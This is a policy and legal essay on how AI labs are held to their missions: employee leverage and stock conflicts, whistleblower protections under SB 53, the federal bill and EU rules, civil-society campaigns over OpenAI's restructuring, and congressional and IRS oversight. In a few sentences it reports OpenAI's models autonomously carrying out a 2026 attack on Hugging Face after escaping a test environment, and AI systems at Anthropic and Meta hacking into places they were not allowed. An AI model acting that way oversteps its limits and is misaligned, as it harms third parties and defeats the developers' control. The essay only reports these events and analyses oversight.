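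The signers presented themselves as defending OpenAI and its mission, rather than their pay. They began by citing their work on AI safety and governance, and said the board had undermined "our mission and company", according to the text DailyAI published. They also told the directors that their conduct "has made it clear you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

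Their most serious complaint was that the directors had said allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. By the employees' account, this was the directors' reply when OpenAI's executives urged them to make way for a "qualified board" that could stabilise the company. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly played a key role in dismissing Altman, said the same day that he deeply regretted it.

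The staff had a reasonable argument, because a nonprofit whose researchers have all moved to Microsoft can do little to steer AGI toward the benefit of humanity. The answer they attributed to the directors was also defensible, since a purpose like OpenAI's could in principle require them to shut the company down. But the board had not identified any decision of Altman's that harmed the mission, so the employees had little to weigh against the obvious damage of losing him.

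The episode is strong evidence that employees have power, but weak evidence that they will use it to support the board charged with the mission. Microsoft's willingness to hire the signers made their threat to leave much more credible, because they could have kept building the same kind of models there. 700 employees who wanted OpenAI to release models more slowly would struggle to find another company willing to hire them all for that purpose. Staff who want a lab to go faster or continue its work will therefore usually have more leverage than staff who want it to stop.

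### What a delayed release could cost an employee

OpenAI's employees also held valuable stock in 2023, and employees of both labs still do. This gives them a financial interest in the decisions they are supposed to watch.

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic owns 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the November 2026 offer price of $83. She finds a problem in a new model, and fixing it would delay the release by three months. If investors responded by cutting the share price 10%, she would lose $166,000 on paper. The loss might become permanent if customers moved to a competitor during the delay.

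The engineer could also lose $830,000 if the model were released early and the problem caused a disaster that halved the share price. Delay would cost her $166,000, which is 20% of that loss, so it makes financial sense for her only if it makes the disaster at least 20 percentage points less likely. A patient in a hospital that the model might disable would probably accept a three-month wait to reduce the risk by one percentage point. The engineer may be conscientious and agree with the patient, but her stock gives her a reason to hope that the problem is minor.

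The 10% is an assumption, and investors might sometimes reward a careful company. They did not seem to do so in September 2026. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that AI-related stocks fell worldwide that month after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

Pledging stock to charity, which Anthropic rewards with extra votes, does not remove the conflict. An engineer who has promised her shares to a malaria charity might feel worse about losing $166,000 meant for bed nets than about losing the same amount meant for herself.

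### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

People leaving OpenAI in 2024 faced a conflict between money and speaking openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning stock he had already earned. To keep it, he had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, risking the money. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

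Such terms distort what the public hears. A former employee could say OpenAI was doing well and keep her stock, but she could lose it for saying the company was reckless. The small number of former employees who criticised the company while those terms applied is therefore weak evidence of what former employees thought.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality terms that kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. They also rejected the labs' claim that special boards and trusts would protect the public, writing that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid oversight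 and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this.

Although only thirteen people signed the letter, a California State Assembly analysis quoted it in support of SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later.

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. That is more signatures than OpenAI's staff collected in 2023, but because the signers worked at different companies, no single lab faced losing nearly all its employees at once.

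One employee can also attract a lot of attention by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said he left partly because the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Reuters reported that alarm about AI grew after his announcement, while senators were negotiating an AI safety bill. But Anthropic lost an employee who might have objected to its next decision. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who stay will tend to be more comfortable with what the lab is doing.

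### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI by filing an amicus brief, a document that people outside a case submit to help the judge (Reuters, *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, 2025). One of them alleged that OpenAI had used its Charter and mission all along as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied that its mission would not change and that it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". Musk later lost the lawsuit because he had filed too late.

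OpenAI had a point, since a former employee who has joined a competitor may have mixed motives, as Musk did. The point is weaker than it was against Musk, because an engineer at Anthropic gains far less from OpenAI's troubles than the owner of xAI does.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, explaining in a footnote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to resolve at that stage. Courts normally hear facts from witnesses, who testify under oath and face questions from the other side, and a brief would have let the former employees skip both. Their knowledge of OpenAI could still reach the court, but only if one of the parties chose to use it, as Musk could have done by asking them for sworn statements.

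Writing to an attorney general requires no such permission. That same month, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and nine other former workers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring, as part of the Not For Private Gain campaign. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signers were "understandably cynical" about Musk (*Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*). OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control the next month, though it is not known how much the former employees influenced that decision.

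### Whom California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives some employees of AI labs more legal protection than they had in 2024. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI as subject to the extra duties, though Anthropic has almost certainly joined it since.

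California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected any employee who reported what she reasonably believed was a violation of the law. SB 53 widened what employees can report by giving AI labs new duties. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An employee who sees her lab ignore one of these duties can now tell the attorney general, and the lab may not punish her for it.

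Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from a "covered employee", which FindLaw's copy of the statute defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of the safety team almost certainly qualifies. A security engineer may, and someone who sells ChatGPT to businesses probably does not. The definition excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts of the bill protected more people, according to San Francisco Public Press.

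The covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
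- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some alarming cases. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model can help a novice break into hospital computers. If a person directs the attack, the risk does not count as catastrophic under SB 53, no matter how many patients might die. The researcher would have to argue that the lab was breaking its published safety plan, misleading the public or violating some other law.

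The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes closer, because OpenAI's models carried it out on their own. But an employee who had warned beforehand that the test environment was insecure would have needed reason to think that an escape might cause a billion dollars of damage. It would be hard to reach that conclusion from a badly configured server alone.

A covered employee can take her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or the public. Large developers must also run an internal channel that she can use anonymously. They must give her monthly updates and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any she has accused. These reports could be useful to a board whose members otherwise depend on managers for bad news.

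If the lab retaliates against an employee for her report, she can sue. Under the text that FindLaw publishes, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the lab's action against her. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. If she wins, the judge can make the lab pay her legal fees. The state can also fine the lab up to $10,000, a trivial amount for a company with revenue in the billions.

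The shift in the burden of proof matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof would help an employee in such a dispute only if the law protected her original report, and concerns about a product's effect on children would rarely meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

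The Institute for Law & AI also questions what happens after an employee makes a report, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the lab has broken no law. He is in a better position with OpenAI, because he could use an employee's report to question the Foundation under charity law. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California could fix much of the law's weakness by interpreting it well.

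Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company discouraged employees from raising safety concerns, according to Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control*, though Pravda.ru is a weak source for a Californian court filing. When he sued, Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of "safety and accountability", Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The lawsuit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, so Bonta does not appear to be suing under SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

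### The federal bill and the European rules

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with sponsors from both parties. It would protect more people and cover more kinds of danger than SB 53, but Congress has not passed it. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The European Union's whistleblower rules have applied to reports about AI since August 2026.

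| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending | In force, though some countries may lag |
| Who has protection | All employees for violations of law; "covered employees" for catastrophic risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others with a working relationship |
| What they can report | Violations of law; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law related to AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Violations of the EU's AI Act and some other EU law |
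| To whom | State or federal authorities; people inside the company with power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress; people inside the company with power to act | Internal channels and public authorities, including the EU's AI Office |
| Remedy for retaliation | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | National remedies under the EU's ban on retaliation |

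The researcher worried about hospital computers would do better under the federal bill, which has no 50-person threshold and applies whether or not a human directed the attack. But she would have to show that the lab had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove those words, because a lab could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as proof that it had acted. Their case is strong, because the lab might have added a filter that any competent hacker could evade, and the researcher would then have to argue about the filter's quality before she could argue about why the lab fired her.

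The bill would let the employee complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if he did not decide within 180 days, sue the lab in federal court and ask for a jury. No contract, including an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration, could take these rights away. The bill would also provide double back pay, but Gitau and colleagues point out that the law on unvested equity, stock an employee has not yet earned in full, is unsettled. If the lab pays its staff largely in stock, the unvested portion could be most of what she lost.

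Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to the press. Kokotajlo, those who wrote the right-to-warn letter and Coxon all had their effect by speaking publicly, so American law gives the least protection to the kind of disclosure that has worked best. Sending people to the authorities first makes some sense, since an engineer who publishes details of a dangerous model might help someone misuse it. As a compromise, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

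In Europe, an employee can report anonymously to the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should confirm receipt within seven working days and normally report on its actions within three months. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able since August 2026 to demand access to a model, require the company to reduce a risk and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anyone with a professional connection to a model's provider can use the reporting tool, so an engineer in San Francisco presumably could too. It is much less clear whether the EU's ban on retaliation would help her if she had a Californian contract and her American employer dismissed her.

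### Whether employees can enforce the mission

An employee has no general right to sue a lab for abandoning its mission. Whistleblower laws protect her job and her pay. If she won a retaliation case, a court could reinstate her, but her win would not be grounds for ordering the lab to withdraw the model she had warned about.

Charity law does not help an ordinary employee either. California's Section 5142 lets a charity's officers and directors sue over a breach of charitable trust, but not the rest of its staff. Most of OpenAI's employees now work for OpenAI Group, which is not a charity. The agreements they signed from 2019 put the Charter first but mainly protect the company. An employee who could prove that a recruiter lied about the mission might sue for fraud, normally to recover her own losses.

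Employees who own stock have slightly more power. At $83 a share, the Anthropic engineer with 20,000 shares would need only one colleague with about 4,100 shares to reach the $2 million threshold for suing the directors over a neglected public benefit. They would sue as stockholders, under a test that favours the directors, and any other stockholders who together held as many shares could bring the same case.

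An OpenAI employee who wants someone to enforce the mission itself would probably do best to take her evidence to the attorney general, who, unlike her, can sue the Foundation or its directors. She could reasonably argue that a breach of charitable trust violates state law, and that section 1102.5 therefore protects her report even if she is not a covered employee under SB 53. An Anthropic employee could send the attorney general the same kind of evidence about her own company, but Anthropic is not a charity, so he would have no charitable trust to enforce.

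## The view that civil-society groups should have a formal role

OpenAI's nonprofit exists to serve the public, including home-care workers in California, whose pay and safety AI may change. Most of these workers have probably never given OpenAI money, owned its stock or worked for it, so they cannot sue as donors, directors or stockholders. A union can speak for them. United Domestic Workers, which represents home-care workers, joined a petition about OpenAI to California's attorney general in April 2025.

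Supporters of a formal role for unions, charities and advocacy groups argue that these groups can hire lawyers, read corporate filings and write to officials for years. Few individuals would do this for a benefit they share with eight billion others. The groups' staff do not usually own stock in the lab, so they lose no money when a release is delayed. The groups can also publish what they find, whereas the attorney general's office would not say whether OpenAI had answered its questions.

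EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that grew out of the petition, has shown how this can work. OpenAI had agreed to buy computing hardware from Cerebras, whose website listed Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo among its investors. ArcaMax reported that the coalition filed a complaint with Attorney General Rob Bonta alleging self-dealing. The investor list shows a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid.

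### Three campaigns with different aims

Less than two months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back, Public Citizen (2024) asked Bonta to investigate whether the for-profit now controlled the nonprofit and, if so, to consider dissolving the nonprofit. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, pointed out that the directors who had tried to supervise Altman had lost their seats, while Microsoft had gained an observer's seat. The employees who threatened to resign had also been waiting to sell stock, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk.

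If OpenAI's nonprofit had been dissolved, its assets would have passed to another charity with similar purposes. Weissman wanted whatever investors paid for control of OpenAI to endow foundations working on AI ethics and safety. He relied on a California statute that lets the attorney general seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. OpenAI could have answered that the legislature wrote the statute for California nonprofits and that only Delaware can dissolve a Delaware corporation.

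More than 50 labour and nonprofit organisations backed the April 2025 petition, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they asked Attorney General Bonta to investigate with forensic accountants and sue to block the restructuring. They wanted him to value everything the nonprofit owned, including its right to control the company, at no less than the $97.4 billion that Elon Musk's consortium had bid. All of it would then go to charities independent of OpenAI.

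The petitioners followed the example of California's health insurers. When Health Net became a for-profit company, it set up the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's stock, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*. After OpenAI promised in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, EyesOnOpenAI still wanted a separate nonprofit to take over assets unrelated to the business. The new nonprofit's board would have been chosen through an open process and had the power to monitor OpenAI's commercial operations, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI’s Nonprofit Governance*.

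*Not for Private Gain*, an open letter released eight days after the petition, opposed giving up control at any price. It described a hypothetical charity for safe nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project. In 1943 the charity sells that control to a company and spends the money on other good works. However much it was paid, it has lost its best chance of making nuclear technology safe.

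Public Citizen, the petitioners and Not For Private Gain all claimed to be defending the public's interest in the OpenAI charity, but their demands differed. If investors had offered $200 billion for control of OpenAI, payable to independent charities working on AI safety, Public Citizen and the petitioners would have got much of what they asked for, while Not For Private Gain would still have objected.

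### OpenAI's reply to the petition

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May 2025 in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*. The table lists the petition's main claims alongside OpenAI's answers.

| The petitioners' claim | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| The restructuring would end the nonprofit's control | The nonprofit will keep control |
| In 2019 OpenAI moved the nonprofit's staff and work into a for-profit, which put charitable assets at risk | The nonprofit received a stake worth fair market value, based on an independent valuation |
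| People with a financial interest overturned Altman's dismissal | There is "zero support" for saying that employees acted only for money |
| OpenAI unlawfully dropped open source from its stated purpose | No specific reply |
| Private profits breach the nonprofit's tax exemption | Charities may control businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation does, and tax status is a federal matter |
| The health insurers set a precedent | The nonprofit is not converting, and the statute used in those cases covers only health facilities |
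| Musk's bid sets a minimum value | The bid was a sham, and control is not changing hands |
| Independent charities should receive the assets | The legal claims are unfounded, so no remedy is due |

OpenAI's first answer was true when OpenAI gave it, but the petitioners had written on 9 April, before OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May. OpenAI's lawyers then accused them of "factual misconceptions" for describing the earlier version, which OpenAI had announced in December.

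The 2019 valuation is a better answer. A charity may sell its property, and if the price was fair, the petitioners would struggle to show that OpenAI gave it away. But the lawyers did not mention the price, so readers of the letter could not check it. The comparison with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, helps OpenAI less because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, whereas outside investors had first claim on most of OpenAI's profits.

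OpenAI overstated its case about the employees. The pending stock sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, which partly supports the petitioners' suspicion, though many employees may have signed out of conviction.

The letter also said that the nonprofit would exchange its existing interests for stock and "access" to the company's technology. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a commentary on the letter, interpreted "access" as something like a commercial partner's licence, without ownership or control of the technology.

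### What the campaigns got

The next table compares OpenAI's December 2024 plan with the October 2025 outcome, drawing mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome | What the campaigns had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit has a minority stockholder's powers | Foundation appoints directors and can halt releases | Full nonprofit control (Not For Private Gain): partly met |
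| Mission before profit | No | On safety and security only | On every decision (Not For Private Gain): partly met |
| Independent majority on the company's board | No commitment | Required | An independent board (Not For Private Gain): largely met |
| Promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI | No commitment | OpenAI Group adopts the Charter, but not in its certificate | Keep the promise (Not For Private Gain): largely met |
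| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No | Yes (Not For Private Gain): not met |
| Profits above the caps | Not mentioned | Go to stockholders | Keep the caps (Not For Private Gain): not met |
| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, by press reports | About $130 billion | Value the assets at $97.4 billion or more (petition): met in amount |
| Who holds the assets | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI's nonprofit | Independent charities (Public Citizen and the petition): not met |

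Most of the successful demands came from the campaign to keep the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI could accept a version of that and still raise money from investors, but handing the assets to an independent charity would have meant giving up control of them.

Some evidence suggests that the campaigns influenced OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided to keep nonprofit control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. But Altman had good reason to be polite to civic leaders, and the attorneys general may have had more influence because they could sue.

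The timing also weakens the case, because OpenAI may already have been moving toward nonprofit control for its own reasons. In February 2025, two months before either April letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit as a defence against Musk's bid. Not For Private Gain itself cited this report.

EyesOnOpenAI describes itself in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) as one of the driving forces that pushed Bonta to investigate. But Bonta says his investigation began around the spring of 2024. OpenAI explored ending nonprofit control later that year, and the coalition formed only after that. Public Citizen's letter of January 2024 is a more plausible trigger because it came before the investigation. The coalition may have made the investigation more thorough, but confirming that would require seeing the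 attorney general's files.

### What the nonprofit's stake was worth

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion because the whole company was worth about $500 billion. In an April 2025 press release, the petitioners had claimed that OpenAI held up to $300 billion in charitable assets (Economic Security Project's *Civic leaders ask the AG to halt OpenAI’s for-profit conversion* (2025)). Their petition cited reports valuing the whole company at $300 billion, so the claim could be right only if the charity was entitled to everything, leaving nothing for Microsoft or any other investor.

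That seems too high, but $130 billion may still have been too low, because the nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the investors' caps. Press reports in 2023 put its ordinary stake at about 2%, so most of its potential wealth lay in that right.

Suppose the caps total $250 billion, the minimum that OpenAI's witness gave in Musk's case, and OpenAI pays out $300 billion in profits over its lifetime. The nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old arrangement, but its 26% share gives it $78 billion. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit receives $260 billion instead of the $750 billion it would have received before. It does worse under the new arrangement if the total payout exceeds about $338 billion. This calculation leaves out its 2%, later stock sales that would shrink the 26%, and the long wait under the old arrangement, which paid the nonprofit only after investors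 had received their money.

Investors who valued the company at $500 billion presumably expected it to pay out more than $338 billion. But OpenAI argued that it could not have raised enough money under the old structure, and said many potential investors had declined because it could not offer ordinary stock. If keeping the caps would have limited lifetime profits to $300 billion, the nonprofit did well to give them up.

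When OpenAI proposed a $100 billion stake for its nonprofit in September 2025, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* said the company should pay at least the difference between its $500 billion valuation and its value with the profit caps still in place. If the company would have been worth $300 billion with the caps, it would owe at least $200 billion. This measures what removing the caps added to the company's value, which could be far more than the nonprofit lost. A charity that can block such a valuable deal has good reason to ask for a large part of the gain, but investors would have little reason to agree if it demanded all of it.

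The Foundation's warrant for more stock pays out only after a tenfold rise in the share price. The nonprofit's old right would probably have been worth most then, so the warrant replaces some of what the nonprofit gave up. Not For Private Gain could not judge how much, because OpenAI had not disclosed the number of shares or the details of the caps. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta for an independent valuation before OpenAI sold stock to the public. By then the coalition estimated that the nonprofit's assets were worth at least $180 billion.

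Much of this wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* noted. One recent round of grants totaled $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the $130 billion.

### Petitions and "special interest" lawsuits

Anyone may petition the attorney general, but he does not have to hold a hearing or explain his decision. EyesOnOpenAI did get a meeting with Bonta in May 2025. A group can also apply to be a relator, but Bonta's office turned Musk down in April 2025, as OpenAI pointed out in its reply.

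Courts in many states also let people with a "special interest" in a charity sue without the attorney general's permission. The plaintiffs usually must belong to a small, clearly defined class of beneficiaries, and they have a better chance if the charity is about to do something drastic.

Employees met this test in *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation*, which New York's highest court decided in 1985. The Knapp Foundation's founding document gave preference to the employees of certain companies, but its directors wanted to transfer all its assets to another foundation that had no such preference. The court let the employees sue because it was clear who belonged to the group and the transfer would have ended their benefits completely.

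Members of the Christian Science church sued its directors over spending on broadcasting and other media. In *Weaver v. Wood* (1997), the highest court in Massachusetts held that they had no standing because their interest was no different from that of the church's members in general, and that their complaint was a matter for the attorney general.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan resembled the transfer in *Alco Gravure* because the nonprofit would have lost the control that made it useful to its beneficiaries. But its beneficiaries are all of humanity, so nobody can claim to belong to a small class of beneficiaries, and an advocacy group cannot change that by recruiting more members.

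A narrower promise might give a smaller group standing to sue. If the Foundation promised 40 named clinics five years of funding and cancelled it after one, the clinics might have a special interest that would let them sue to restore the funding, but probably not to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

*Not for Private Gain* called for people with a special interest to be able to enforce OpenAI's duty to put its mission first, but it did not say who would qualify. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta gives no outside group that right.

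### OpenAI's commission and its subpoenas

On 15 April 2025, the week after the petition, OpenAI named civic leaders as advisers on a new commission it had designed to guide its nonprofit's charitable work. They included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Monica Lozano, a former newspaper editor and education official. Robert Ross, another adviser, used to run the California Endowment, a health foundation whose current chief executive had signed the petition.

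The commission asked many organisations, including every petitioner, how the nonprofit could do good in areas such as health and education. But OpenAI chose the commissioners and did not have to follow their advice. That advice concerned how the nonprofit should spend its money, while the petitioners were mainly asking whether OpenAI's nonprofit should hold the money at all.

OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over its restructuring, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. One subpoena went to Encode, an AI policy group that had supported Musk's request for an injunction and helped run Not For Private Gain. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

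OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk, a competitor, was paying for the campaigns against it. Messages to legislators have much less to do with that question. Even a reasonable subpoena takes money and staff time away from a small charity's campaign, while the expense is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. A group with a formal role in supervising OpenAI would probably need some protection from demands like these.

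### Who chose the groups, and who pays them

The public did not elect Weissman or the leaders who signed the petition. Bonta is accountable to California's voters, but an advocacy group can misjudge what the public wants for years and keep its funding. Members of the unions that signed can vote out their leaders, but those members joined to bargain over pay and presumably gave little thought to AI.

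The disagreement among the campaigns strengthens this objection. If Bonta had given one of them authority to speak for the public, he would have had to decide whether the public preferred a well-funded independent charity or a nonprofit that kept control of OpenAI. The petitioners also wrote repeatedly about the interests of Californians, who make up about half a percent of the people OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to serve.

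Money could influence the groups too. Public Citizen says it takes no money from corporations or governments. Neither its letters to Bonta nor Not For Private Gain's updates name the donors who paid for the work. Several large grant-makers signed the petition, including the James Irvine Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up.

Two other signatories, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, were created through the health-insurer conversions that the petitioners cited as a model, so they know from experience how such a transfer can work. But the petition asked Bonta to give OpenAI's assets to "new or existing" charities, so some signatories might have been candidates to receive them. There is no evidence that any of them signed for that reason. A state that gave such groups a formal role could still require them to disclose their funders and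 bar them from receiving assets transferred with their help.

A right to comment would avoid most of these problems, because no one would have to decide which group represents the public. When OpenAI gives the attorney general its 21 days' notice of a major change, he could publish a summary, invite comments from anyone and require OpenAI to answer the serious ones in writing. OpenAI would object to revealing confidential deals, sometimes with good reason. Three weeks is short, but some groups can respond in that time. Public Citizen sent its objections to the $100 billion stake the day after OpenAI announced it.

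## The view that lawmakers and general law should represent the public

Legislators and most state attorneys general have to win public elections, unlike Public Citizen, OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees. Legislators can also make general law, which applies to every company whether or not it has a mission, and attorneys general can enforce it.

A mission binds only the lab that adopted it. Even if OpenAI kept to its Charter perfectly, another company's model could still shut down a hospital's computers, and patients could lose their operations. Anthropic and Meta have both found their AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

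Insiders also largely determine what a mission means. The OpenAI Foundation's directors decide whether a release serves humanity, and few outsiders can challenge their decision. A legislature can write specific rules, as California's did in SB 53, and a judge with no stake in the lab decides whether it has followed them.

General law is most useful to people who never supported a lab. A donor can complain that OpenAI let her down, but a home-care worker who had never heard of its mission cannot. But the worker can vote and ask her representatives for protection from a dangerous product without showing that anyone promised her anything.

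### What Altman told the Senate

Some lawmakers were also mission supporters, if OpenAI's unusual structure made them more inclined to trust it. Sam Altman described that structure under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He explained in his written testimony that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit and that its directors had to further the mission. Most directors were independent, and those directors held no equity. "Binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept everything above the caps. When a senator asked about his pay, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. He also proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models.

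The testimony still roughly describes OpenAI's control and independent directors, but its account of profits is outdated because the October 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave stockholders the value above them.

No law lets Congress hold Altman or OpenAI to testimony that was true in 2023 but later stopped being true. Lying to Congress is a federal crime, but a prosecutor has to prove that the witness knew his statement was false when he made it, and OpenAI's profit caps existed when Altman testified in May 2023. A witness has no general duty to update the committee when the facts change, and describing a company's structure to a committee does not create a contract to keep it. The Justice Department, not the committee, decides whether to prosecute, and it normally has five years to bring charges.

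In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant to mislead. A lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company once had one, without mentioning that he had once had a personal account too. AFP reported in May 2026 that Altman holds no OpenAI shares himself but has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up investor that owns some. If he had the same interest in 2023, his answer about equity was incomplete, but *Bronston* would be an obvious defence to a perjury charge based on it.

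Senators who valued the profit caps could have tried to write them into law while OpenAI was still recommending them. They could also call Altman back to explain what changed. That would embarrass him but would not restore the caps.

### Documents, tax status and stock-market rules

Congressional committees can collect information. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman asking for OpenAI's rules and procedures on conflicts of interest, AFP reported. A chairman's letter is a request, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena. If the committee found that OpenAI's rules were weak, it could not order the company to adopt better ones, and Congress would have to pass a law to require them.

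The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, is better placed than a Senate committee to act when a charity changes course. A charity can rely on its tax exemption only while its purposes and methods stay substantially as it described them to the IRS. OpenAI told the IRS that it planned no role in developing commercial products, so the IRS could reasonably ask whether the exemption still fits. In May 2006, the IRS announced the results of audits of 41 credit-counselling organisations, many of which had become sellers of debt-repayment plans. It had revoked, proposed to revoke or otherwise ended the exemptions of all 41. A Senate subcommittee had held hearings on the industry two years earlier.

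Nobody has reported a similar IRS review of OpenAI, but one could be under way because tax records are confidential. Revoking the Foundation's tax exemption would also be a poor way to help the public beneficiaries. If the Foundation lost its exemption and then sold $130 billion of stock that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $27 billion in federal corporate tax, at the 21% rate, that could have gone to its mission. Penalizing insiders would do less harm. The IRS can charge an insider who takes an excessive benefit from a public charity 25% of the excess, and another 200% if the insider fails to return it.

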